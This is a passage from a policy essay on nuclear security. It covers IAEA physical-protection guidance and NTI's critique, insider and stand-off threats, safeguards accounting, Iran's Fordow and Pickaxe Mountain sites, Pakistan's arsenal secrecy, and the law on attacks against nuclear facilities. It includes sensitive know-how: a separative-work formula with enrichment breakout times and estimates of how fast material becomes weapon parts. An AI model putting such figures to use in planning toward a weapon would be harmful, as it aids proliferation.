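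Regulators differ in how much they leave to the operator. Some prescribe particular measures, such as a type of lock or a minimum number of guards. Inspectors can check these easily, and the state doesn't have to share its threat assessment with a company. But if the prescribed measures turn out to be too weak, the state is at fault, because the operator did as it was told. Other regulators set a required result and let the operator choose how to reach it. This approach suits the plutonium plant better, since the company can balance barriers against response time. But the state has to give the company secret information about possible attackers, and the approach works only if both the company and the regulator have expertise. A state can combine the approaches, for example by requiring results for its most dangerous material and prescribing measures for the rest.

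Once the plant is running, inspectors should visit both with and without warning, sometimes at night or during maintenance shutdowns. If they find a failed sensor, the operator must immediately compensate for it, perhaps by posting extra guards, and then repair it. The operator must also report attempted break-ins, missing material, leaks of secret information and attacks on important computers.

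Paper checks and equipment tests can't show whether the whole system works. The IAEA guide therefore recommends that, at least every two to three years, a mock attack team try to defeat the guards in a force-on-force exercise. Smaller tests may take place annually. A regulator may also hire an outside specialist, for example to attack a sample barrier with the tools listed in the design basis threat and time how long it lasts.

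NTI thinks Revision 5 defines performance testing too much as a compliance check, which establishes whether equipment works as designed and meets its requirements. The vault sensor in the example would pass such a check because it detects intruders 90% of the time, as its designers intended, even though it detects them too late. NTI wants the highest-risk sites to run exercises in which the mock attackers genuinely try to win. It also wants the people who manage the tests to be independent of those who run the security system, because few managers want to see their own system defeated.

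### Insiders, stand-off weapons and larger attacks

The interruption calculation assumes that attackers come from outside and have to break through barriers, which an employee with a pass doesn't have to do. In Revision 5, the IAEA warns that insiders can use their access, authority and knowledge to get around protective measures. It asks states to give insiders "due attention" and recommends using a plant's records of its nuclear material to deter and detect gradual theft.

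NTI considers this too little. Insiders took part in nearly every nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. Almost all known thefts of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium involved bulk material, usually powder, which is easier to remove in small amounts. At the imaginary plant, an employee who took 20 grams of plutonium a day would have two kilograms, a Category I quantity, after 100 days. Barriers would not delay the employee, and the response force would not be sent out. Only careful weighing and record-keeping, exit searches, or a colleague's suspicion could reveal the theft.

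Sabotage by an insider can be quicker. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in Belgium, and investigators never identified the person. They did discover that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium then expanded surveillance and made wider use of rules requiring two or three people to be present for sensitive work. These rules help most against an insider acting alone, and less if colleagues conspire or trust each other so much that nobody watches.

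In a stand-off attack, the attackers fire a weapon or send a drone from a distance. They never need to enter the site, so fences do not delay them and the guards may have nobody to intercept. Protection then depends on factors such as wall thickness, distance from the site boundary and the position of essential equipment. Revision 5 ties protection against stand-off attack to whatever the state includes in its threat assessment or design basis threat. A state that leaves such weapons out of both has not clearly broken any recommendation, which is a large gap now that drones are cheap. NTI proposes adding attacks that use new technologies, including digital ones, to the paragraph on stand-off attack.

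The design basis threat also sets the largest attack the operator has to prepare for. The government has the main responsibility for anything larger, although the operator's barriers may still gain time and its staff still have to limit the damage. Under an American rule of 1967, a reactor operator need not design its plant to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government.

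In practice, the police or the army provide the armed response at many sites, even for attacks within the design basis threat. At these sites, the IAEA wants clear written arrangements and regular joint exercises. If thieves get material off the site, the operator has little authority to chase them, and the state usually leads the search.

The IAEA guide covers theft of material for a nuclear explosive and sabotage that causes radiological harm. It says that states may also want to protect a plant for its economic importance or to keep the electricity on, but gives no advice on how to do so. An attacker who only wanted to black out a city could therefore choose a target at the plant that the guidance barely covers.

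### A revision due in 2029

The IAEA began reviewing Revision 5 in 2019. More than 100 participants from over 60 member states joined three meetings, and the review ended with a recommendation for limited changes. The Agency's December 2024 plan allows about two years for drafting, until February 2027. Member states are to comment later that year, and the Agency hopes to publish Revision 6 in the second quarter of 2029. On that schedule, Revision 6 would appear ten years after the review began and eighteen years after Revision 5.

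The planned topics include insiders, computer security, new threats, new protective technologies and the connection between security and safety. The Agency also wants advice on maintaining protection during pandemics and natural disasters. But to keep the recommendations stable, it has asked drafters to leave the structure and level of detail mostly unchanged and to consider putting new advice in lower-level guides where possible. When national laws and export contracts refer to a document, even a helpful change in wording can create legal work in dozens of countries.

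NTI would like the Agency to go further. It wants states to run formal programmes against insider threats, treat continuous improvement as a basic principle, and hold weapons-usable material at as few sites as possible. According to NTI, no edition of INFCIRC/225 has addressed reducing the number of sites, although guarding fewer could lower both the risk of theft and the cost.

NTI also challenges the assumption that only terrorists and criminals attack nuclear plants, citing state-sponsored terrorism, deliberate attacks on energy infrastructure, and the coercion of nuclear plants during armed conflict. It concludes that nuclear security can't be "viewed solely through the lens of non-state terrorist threats", even though state attacks fall outside the Agency's traditional remit.

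The facts support NTI, but its own proposals show how hard it is to act on them. NTI suggests a minimum threat that every nuclear power plant and every holder of Category I material should be able to resist. This includes a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders in more than one team, cooperation between the insider and outsiders, cyberattacks, drones, and plausible tactics that nobody has yet used. It does not include an attack by a foreign army. For long crises, NTI mostly recommends plans for maintaining power, cooling, staff and regulatory oversight when normal routines break down.

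That is probably as far as an operator's duties can sensibly go. A company that had to defeat an air force would need its own air defences. Its plant would start to resemble a military base, which might worry neighbours who had not been concerned by its guards.

### What foreign governments can learn

A country downwind of the imaginary plant has good reason to ask whether the guards could arrive in 240 seconds, but it has no right to an answer. Article 14 of the Convention requires each party to inform the IAEA of the laws and regulations that put the treaty into effect, and the Agency passes this information to the other parties. A neighbour can learn from these reports that a regulator exists and what powers it has. The reports don't have to include test results, the design basis threat or the condition of the site's fences.

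Principle L, on confidentiality, explains much of this silence. The IAEA advises states to protect information about the location of theft and sabotage targets, the design of the protection system and the tactics of the response force. Information about known weaknesses should be especially well protected, and only trustworthy people who need the information for their work should have it. The IAEA also advises states to punish leaks. The protected information includes most of the inputs to the interruption calculation. A thief could do little with the result of 0.85 alone, but the figures behind it would show which sensors to avoid and when to switch from stealth to speed. A neighbouring state would need the same figures to check the result.

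Since 1996, states have been able to invite a review by the Agency's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). Foreign specialists compare the country's laws and practices with the Convention and INFCIRC/225, and usually visit at least one site. They then give the host a confidential report with recommendations and examples of good practice. The host decides whether to act on it and whether to publish any of it, and a few states have released edited versions. The specialists examine guards, locks and procedures, while safeguards inspectors separately check whether the plant is diverting plutonium.

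NTI counts more than 100 of these advisory missions, over half since Revision 5 appeared. But only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities have asked for one in the past five years. Revision 5 doesn't mention the missions, and NTI wants the next edition to recommend them. Using them more would improve security but give foreign governments only limited reassurance. Hosts can show visitors their weaknesses because the visitors will keep them confidential. If every report went to neighbouring countries, hosts would have more reason to fix problems just before a visit and hide what they couldn't fix. A government that expects a bad result can also choose not to invite a mission.

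At the Nuclear Security Summits, more than 30 countries, including most of those with weapons-usable material, publicly promised to set up programmes against insider threats. In December 2016 the United States sent their joint statement to the IAEA, which published it as INFCIRC/908. The statement goes further than Revision 5, which does not require such programmes, but it is still only a promise, and outsiders mostly have to rely on each government's account of what it has done.

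### American teams at Russian sites

Foreigners have seen the most of other countries' nuclear security where they helped pay for it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that unpaid workers or criminals would sell Russian plutonium and highly enriched uranium. From the early 1990s, the United States helped Russian sites install fences, cameras, stronger doors, radiation detectors at exits, and better systems for measuring and recording nuclear material. American specialists worked alongside Russian ones in places that the Soviet authorities had kept off public maps.

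The American and Russian governments wanted the same result and had worked together for years, but confidentiality still caused constant arguments over access to Russian sites. American officials had to show Congress that the equipment was in place and that the sites were using it. Russian security officials worried that visitors would learn about weapons production or weak points in the defences. The two governments signed an agreement on access in 2001, but Russia still kept American teams out of its warhead assembly plants. At some sensitive sites, the two sides used photographs and written assurances instead of visits.

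The main agreement covering the work expired in 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, both governments cut back their nuclear contacts. That December, Russian officials told the Americans that from the start of 2015 Russia would no longer accept help with security at most of its sites.

US-Russian cooperation is the most useful case in the nuclear record for judging whether rivals can work together on protection, and it gives reasons for both hope and doubt. The two states had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, yet they spent about twenty years making nuclear material harder to steal. The US government evidently did not think that better security at Russian nuclear sites threatened the United States. But both governments feared the same thieves, and Russia needed the money. Russia later refused further help, partly out of pride and partly because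 it said it could now pay for its own security. American access had depended on good relations, so it ended when a worried government would have valued it most. The fences and detectors stayed, but the Americans could no longer see whether anyone was maintaining them.

NTI suggests less intrusive ways to build confidence that would not depend on two governments being friendly. States could publish their security regulations and budgets, and regulators could include judgements about nuclear security in their annual reports. After a serious incident, a government could explain what went wrong and how it responded, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The American regulator already does something similar. It stages mock attacks at every nuclear power plant at least once every three years and publishes overall results, so outsiders can see that some plants do badly without learning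 how to get into them.

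## What separates peaceful nuclear activity from preparation for a weapon

A foreign government that knew every detail of the imaginary plutonium plant's defences could work out how hard the plant would be to rob, but not whether the country meant to use the plutonium for fuel or bombs. Physical protection is designed for a state that is guarding its material from someone else. Hiroshima for Peace's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* quotes the IAEA's definition of a nuclear security threat as "a person or group of persons" with the motivation, intention and capability to commit criminal or unauthorised acts. If a government orders its own scientists to take plutonium out of the vault for a weapon, they are authorised to do so and the guards will let them.

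Under Article 1A of the amended Convention, the treaty's purpose is to protect material and facilities "used for peaceful purposes". This phrase limits the treaty's scope, but no article requires anyone to check that the use is peaceful.

Safeguards, a system of declarations, material accounting and inspections separate from physical protection, are used to distinguish peaceful nuclear activity from preparation for a weapon. The two systems are easy to confuse because they use some of the same equipment. According to a text published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, people uncritically use hardware and methods designed for domestic protection in treaty monitoring. An operator's camera may work well for catching burglars, but a foreign inspector can't rely on it because the government under inspection could feed it old pictures.

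### Declarations, accounts and inspections

Most safeguards follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and accept comprehensive safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) offer a list of civil facilities, and the IAEA selects some to inspect. By June 2025, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2025).

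A state under comprehensive safeguards first declares its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it. This design information covers each plant's layout, the form and quantity of the material, and its route through the plant. Inspectors use it to decide where to take measurements and place cameras and seals, then visit to check that each plant matches its description.

Material accounting resembles a bank audit. Inspectors take the amount of material in the plant at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find at the end. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), a report on Iran to the Agency's board, gives figures for Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Natanz enriches uranium, or raises its share of uranium-235, by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges. Between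 November 2008 and October 2009, Iran fed 10,412 kilograms of the gas into the centrifuges and took out 814 kilograms of enriched product and 9,080 kilograms of depleted and waste gas.

That left 518 kilograms to explain. The Agency judged that most of it had stayed in the plant's cold traps, which freeze gas out of the pipes, and that the amount was plausible for a plant of this design. Its inspectors made 31 unannounced visits between March 2007 and November 2009. Dust samples from the building showed no uranium enriched beyond the declared limit of 5%.

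These checks work well on material that a state has declared. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme and had hidden part of it inside its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA had been concentrating on declared material and was poorly equipped to find anything else (IAEA, 2015).

In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state then reports on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples outside declared locations. In June 2025, 144 states had such a protocol in force.

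For a state with both agreements, the Agency may eventually conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, a finding it calls the broader conclusion. In a statement to the Agency's board, the EU (2026) counted 75 states with this conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. Reaching it can take many years because inspectors have to satisfy themselves that a state's declaration is complete as well as accurate.

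Inspectors can establish whether a government's account of its nuclear activity is accurate and complete, but safeguards do not measure its intentions. To plan inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maps every plausible technical route by which a country could get material for a bomb. Under the IAEA's safeguards glossary, this analysis involves no judgement about whether the state wants to follow one. The distinction that safeguards enforce is also not exactly the one between civil and military use, since a state may withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and makes no explosives with the material.

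### Significant quantities and breakout time

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the Agency plans its work around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). For uranium below 20%, which needs further enrichment before use in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

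The imaginary plant's 40 kilograms of plutonium therefore make five significant quantities. Category I protection starts at two kilograms, a quarter of one significant quantity. Guards have good reason to stop a thief who has taken too little for a bomb, while inspectors look for signs that a state has taken enough for one.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. The Agency's figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms, while the US Department of Energy uses 4. Lowering the Agency's figure to match would mean inspecting about twice as often, and Moore considers the Agency chronically short of money. The figure therefore reflects the Agency's budget as well as a technical estimate.

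How often inspectors must visit also depends on how quickly a state could turn stolen material into metal parts for a weapon. The Agency estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three weeks for pure compounds such as the powder in the imaginary vault. It would take one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20% enrichment. These estimates assume that the state has already built its workshops and tested the rest of the device.

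Breakout time usually means how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. For uranium, analysts divide the enrichment effort required by the effort its centrifuges can supply. They measure effort in separative work units. If F kilograms of uranium go in, and P kilograms of product and T kilograms of leftovers (the tails) come out, the work is

P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)],

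and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, tails and feed.

The table applies this to a plant with 3,000 centrifuges that each supply one unit a year, slightly more than Iran's basic model, the IR-1, supplies in practice. The goal is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90%. The calculation assumes tails of 0.3%, 1% and 20% respectively, and no time lost rearranging the machines.

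| Starting material | Work needed | Time with 3,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | About 5,400 units | About 21 months |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | About 1,100 units | About 4 months |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | About 60 units | About 8 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, reaching 5% means removing about 860 of the other atoms, and going from 5% to 60% means removing about 128 more. Going from 60% to 90% then means removing only about four more. A stock of uranium at 60% is therefore much closer to a weapon than it might seem from the percentage.

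A state would then need a week or more to make metal parts, and probably longer to produce a deliverable weapon. The estimate also covers only the centrifuges and uranium that analysts know about. American officials wanted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to keep breakout time at a year or more, up from two or three months. The deal did this by limiting centrifuges, enrichment levels and uranium stocks. Inspectors had to check all of these, so their access limits how accurate an estimate of breakout time can be.

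### Why Fordow alarmed other governments

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the Agency by letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. The site, at Fordow, is inside a mountain about 20 kilometres north of Qom. Four days later the United States, the United Kingdom and France publicly revealed the plant as a secret project, and Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) gives the same account. An Iranian reply, *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility*, called that account disinformation on the grounds that Iran had reported the plant itself. American officials believed Iran had written only because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret.

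Iran openly described the plant as protection against attack. In its letters to the Agency, it cited its right to protect sensitive facilities with "passive defense systems", in this case the rock around the plant. Iran said that foreign governments had threatened Natanz and other targets, so its atomic energy organisation had asked for a fortified site where enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed.

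If protection includes hardening, this case contradicts the claim that nobody treats nuclear protection as a threat. But burial was only one of several things that alarmed other governments at the same time.

In the Agency's view, Iran broke a rule by not declaring the Fordow plant sooner. Under the traditional version of the rule, Code 3.1, a state had to supply design information at least 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a new plant. The modified version requires preliminary information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 but stopped applying it in March 2007. It expected Fordow to start operating in 2011, so its letter declaring the plant came before the older rule's deadline.

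The Agency answered that Iran was still bound by the modified rule. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* gives the legal argument that Iran and the Agency had made a binding agreement, which neither could change alone. In 2009 Iran was the only state with significant nuclear activities and comprehensive safeguards that was not applying the modified rule. The UN Security Council later decided that Iran must apply it (IAEA, 2010).

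Iran told inspectors that it assigned the Fordow site to the nuclear programme and started work on the plant in the second half of 2007. Those dates suited Iran, because it had dropped the modified rule a few months earlier. Satellite images showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work on the plant began in 2006. If the governments were right, Iran concealed the plant while it still accepted the duty to declare it. The construction before 2007 does not settle the matter, because Iran described Fordow as one of several emergency shelters it had prepared for various organisations.

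Fordow's size added to the suspicion. President Barack Obama said that its size and configuration did not fit a peaceful programme. Inspectors found that Iran was building it to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 units of separative work a year, so Fordow would have taken over thirty years to enrich one year's fuel. The same machines could have produced a significant quantity from uranium enriched to 5% in about four months. Natanz could not fuel a reactor in 2009 either, but Iran planned it on an industrial scale, with about 23,600 centrifuges in one of its two halls.

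Iran's explanation partly answers this argument. A reserve plant meant to let a programme continue after an attack doesn't need to fuel a reactor. It would be small whether Iran wanted to preserve a civil industry or to have a way to build a bomb that no enemy could block.

The enrichment level, by contrast, can't explain the alarm in 2009. Iran declared a ceiling of 5%, which is normal for reactor fuel, and the Fordow plant had no centrifuges or uranium yet. Iran began enriching to 20% there in 2012 and stopped enriching there under the 2015 deal. It resumed in 2019, after the United States had left the deal, and reached 60% at Fordow in 2022. These steps made the suspicions of 2009 look better founded, but they followed years of sanctions and attacks on Iran's programme, so they can't prove what Iran originally intended.

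Inspectors with a right of entry could examine Iran's Fordow plant even though the mountain above it kept out bombs and satellite cameras. In October 2009 they went into every area, photographed the equipment, took samples, and confirmed that the plant matched Iran's description. In early 2023 inspectors found particles of uranium there enriched to almost 84%, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations.

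In 2009 the Agency complained about late notice, unclear purpose and doubtful dates. Its board also passed a resolution, circulated by the UN (2009), urging Iran to suspend construction, apply the modified rule, explain the plant's purpose and chronology, and confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared plant. The Agency's director general wrote that the late declaration reduced confidence that Iran had no other hidden facilities, a concern reflected in the board's last request.

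In August 2009, around the time of the Fordow case, Iran told the Agency that it would install an analytical laboratory underground at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan. The Agency asked for details of the layout, equipment and installation schedule. This suggests that moving declared work underground can be handled through correspondence, and that Fordow became a crisis more because Iran disclosed it late than because it was inside a mountain. The comparison proves little about underground sites in general, because a laboratory is much less alarming than an enrichment plant.

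### Tunnels that inspectors have not entered

In 2020 Iran began digging into a mountain just south of Natanz, which foreign analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Iran said the halls would replace a destroyed above-ground workshop for assembling advanced centrifuges. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, the old workshop was designed to assemble about 6,000 centrifuges a year, and the new halls are probably at least 100 metres deep. Other analysts estimate 80 to 100 metres, which may still be deeper than Fordow.

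Iran therefore gave a purpose at the start, and it was plausible, since someone had wrecked the earlier workshop and rebuilding it underground would protect it. But Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* reports that inspectors have never visited. The problem is partly legal, because comprehensive safeguards mainly cover nuclear material, and a factory that assembles centrifuges need not contain any. The Additional Protocol would cover such a factory, but Iran has applied its protocol only for limited periods and stopped in 2021.

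Using satellite imagery, Bermudez (2026) found more construction at the site in 2026 than at any earlier time, as described in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*. His colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, think Iran has moved from digging tunnels to fitting them out. They could neither confirm nor rule out an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside, according to ABP Live's *Iran's Nuclear Site Sees Construction Surge Days After Trump Strike Threat* (2026).

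Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, made much the same point about the limits of satellite images and called for the Agency to inspect the site, but his government then arranged no visit. The American president, Donald Trump, has repeatedly threatened to attack the mountain. The US government is reacting to the fact that it doesn't know what the site contains and may soon be unable to destroy it.

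Uncertainty about the rest of Iran's programme has grown since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several nuclear sites and the Agency stopped its inspections. Before the attacks, inspectors calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Some inspections resumed for a time. In November 2025 the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had visited many facilities that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In February 2026 Iran wrote that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under threat of attack, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency. That month the Agency told its members that Iran had stored some of the uranium enriched to 60% underground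 at Isfahan. The Agency had never before named a storage place for this material, as the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026) noted.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. Since then the Agency has reported only one visit, to the Bushehr power plant in September. Some accounts of its latest report call this the only visit since June 2025, but Grossi's statement of November 2025 contradicts this. In September 2026 the Agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations.

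In that report, dated 13 November 2026, the Agency wrote that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). This is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything, a distinction stressed by Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that published what it said was the full text. But the last line of the breakout table depends on how much 60% enriched uranium Iran can reach and how many centrifuges it still has. Outsiders can now only guess at either number, so estimates of a few days and a few years are both hard to refute.

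Iran was late to declare an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors had still not visited it more than a year later. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in tunnels under Isfahan. Seventeen months after the declaration, the IAEA could not confirm the plant's location or condition.

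Iran blames the attackers. In a note carried by Mehr News Agency (2026), its mission in Vienna argues that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime and that the United States and Israel bombed sites that were under inspection. It also complains that Grossi's public remarks give material to people with hostile intentions. The IAEA replies that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement, and legally it seems right, since the agreement contains no exception for war. But Iran's practical complaint has some force. Declaring a site shows enemies where to aim, and it did not protect the sites Iran had declared, which any state now choosing between an inspected plant and a hidden one will have noticed.

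### Pakistan's hidden arsenal

Pakistan relies on secrecy for protection even more than Iran does, though it is known to have nuclear weapons. It tested them in 1998 and never joined the NPT. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists it with India and Israel as the states where the Agency inspects only specified items. Those inspections don't cover its weapons, and neither does the Convention, which excludes military material, so foreign governments can learn how the weapons are secured only from Pakistan or by spying.

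The *Washington Post* reported that Pakistan's army had begun moving weapon components to at least six new secret locations within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dispersal makes sense against an enemy state, because India, or an American force sent to seize the weapons, would have to find and reach every location instead of a single large bunker.

Spreading weapons across more sites and moving them between sites can make theft easier, because more sites need more guards and weapons are most exposed in transit. In 2011 the *Atlantic* magazine reported that Pakistan sometimes moved nuclear components, and even complete weapons, in ordinary-looking vans without visible escorts, to keep American satellites from following them. Pakistan's government dismissed the article as fiction. If the report was accurate, Pakistan had given up some protection against terrorists to gain protection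 against the United States, which was then its ally.

Foreign help with security raised the same fear. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The money paid for training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and devices for detecting nuclear material. Pakistan would not let American officials see where or how it used much of the equipment. Pakistani officers also worried that any American technology built into the warheads might contain a hidden switch to disable them.

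Pakistan's suspicion of American help was reasonable. An American engineer who installs a better alarm learns where the vault is, how the guards work and perhaps how many weapons are inside. The American press was then discussing plans for seizing Pakistan's weapons in a crisis. Russian officials had similar worries about American visitors, but Russia's arsenal was so large that a few visits to storage sites could hardly put all of it at risk. Each visit is a much greater risk for a state with a small arsenal.

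Pakistan is therefore an exception to the idea that physical protection threatens nobody. No one objected to its guards, and the United States wanted them to be better, but Pakistan feared what foreigners would learn by helping.

### Fences, tunnels and secrecy

Every declared nuclear plant is supposed to have guards, gates and cameras, so a neighbour learns nothing about intentions from seeing them. None of the complaints about Fordow or Pickaxe Mountain cites them as evidence of a weapons programme.

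A fence attracts more notice at an unexplained site. In November 2026, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, reported that Iran had started to fence a newly found tunnel complex near Behjatabad, midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. They could not tell its purpose, according to Cook (2026) in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, and the fence suggested only that Iran valued whatever was inside. Another analyst, Sam Lair, thought the complex might be a missile base because its location and tunnel entrances resembled those of existing bases.

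Burying a plant is harder to interpret. Iran said it feared attack, and the bombing of 2025 showed that the danger was real, but a state planning to build a weapon would also have wanted its plant under a mountain. While other governments can still destroy a plant, they can wait to see what happens there. Once it is too deep to hit, they depend on inspectors for warning and on diplomacy for a remedy. This gives them a reason to attack before the digging is finished, particularly if inspectors can't get in.

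Concealment did the most damage in Iran's case, but secrecy about a site's exact location or defences is different from secrecy about its existence or purpose. Pakistan hides where its weapons are, but other governments already know the weapons exist, so they worry mainly about theft and war. Iran hid a plant whose purpose was in dispute. It could have declared Fordow in 2007, when by its own account construction began, and still built it under the same depth of rock. Inspectors would then have had two more years to watch what Iran was building.

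## Attacks by states on nuclear sites and data centres

The Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 had guards and fences, and inspectors visited them regularly until the bombing began. Physical-protection rules did not prohibit the attacks. Other parts of international law govern attacks on another state's nuclear sites, and governments have often broken those rules.

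### What the Convention leaves to other law

In the text published by the Centre for International Law, Article 2(4) of the amended Convention excludes what armed forces do during an armed conflict, because the law of war covers that. It also excludes the official activities of a state's military at other times, as far as other international rules apply to them. Negotiators took this wording almost unchanged from a 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings. A further sentence states that nothing in the Convention authorises anyone to use or threaten force against peaceful nuclear material or facilities. The Convention's preamble also quotes the general ban on force in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter.

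The law that applies to a rocket attack on a reactor building depends on who fired the rocket and when. If terrorists fired it, knowing that radiation would probably kill people, the Convention's rules on prosecution and extradition apply to them. If an enemy air force fired it during a war, the Convention does not apply to the pilot, and a court would apply the law of war. If soldiers fired it in peacetime, the main question would be whether their government had broken the UN Charter. The sentence on authorisation prevents that government from arguing that the Convention permits whatever it does not cover.

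A state that joins the Convention therefore promises to guard its own plants, but its neighbours do not promise to leave them alone.

Article 2(4) excludes the activities of armed forces and military forces from the Convention but does not mention intelligence services. A civilian agent who sabotaged a plant in peacetime would not clearly fit either exclusion, so the host state could plausibly treat the agent as an ordinary criminal under the Convention. But the Convention defines sabotage as an act that could endanger people through radiation, so breaking machinery without risking a release would not count.

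### Rules against attacking nuclear sites

The UN Charter forbids member states from using force against another state except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. It gives nuclear plants the same protection as any other target. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen, but far fewer accept a strike on a programme that might produce a weapon years later. Most attacks on nuclear sites have targeted programmes of this kind.

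Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, even when they are military targets, if an attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

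Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has two large gaps. It covers nuclear power stations but not enrichment plants or research reactors, which get only the general protection that the law of war gives to civilian property. It also binds only the Protocol's parties, which number about 175 but do not include the United States, Israel, Iran, India or Pakistan.

The same article bars attacks on defences built solely to guard a power station, as long as their crews fight only to protect the station and their weapons can only repel an attack on it. An air-defence battery that could also cover an army's advance would not qualify. The rule is probably the closest that the law of war comes to treating a site's armed protection as harmless, and it can do so because the weapons are limited to defending the site.

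In a 1985 resolution, the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members, declared that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities, or threat of one, violates the UN Charter, international law and the Agency's Statute. In 1990 it added that an attack on a facility under safeguards would require the Security Council to act immediately. These resolutions express members' views but do not legally bind them. Within four months of the 1990 vote, American aircraft bombed two small research reactors in Iraq that were under safeguards. The UN had authorised force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, but the authorisation did not mention reactors.

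India and Pakistan have the only agreement against attacking nuclear sites that has clearly lasted. Their prime ministers signed it on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in 1991. Each country promises not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, and not to help anyone else do so. The agreement covers power and research reactors, plants for fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing, and other places that hold nuclear material or large amounts of radioactive material. Every 1 January the two governments exchange lists of their installations, with the latitude and longitude of each.

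In January 2025, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 34th consecutive year. The exchanges had continued through a war in 1999 and air strikes by both countries in 2019. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles and drones. Rumours spread that India had hit a suspected Pakistani nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, but the Indian air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation.

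It's hard to know how much of this restraint comes from the agreement. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and fallout from a bombed reactor could drift back over the border, so each had strong reasons to hold back anyway. The agreement has no inspections, and each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving an enrichment plant off its first list. Unusually, it protects installations whether or not their purpose is peaceful, so neither government can escape its promise by accusing the other of making bombs. This may help explain why the agreement has lasted. Pakistan carefully hides its weapons, but on these terms it is willing to give India the coordinates of its plants every year.

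### From Osirak to Zaporizhzhia

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq was a party to the NPT and accepted safeguards. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq intended to make plutonium for bombs.

The Security Council rejected that argument. In Resolution 487, it voted unanimously, with United States support, to condemn the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel not to repeat it. It described the raid as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and urged Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. The Agency suspended technical aid to Israel, according to Israel National News. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel has never accepted safeguards at Dimona, its main nuclear site.

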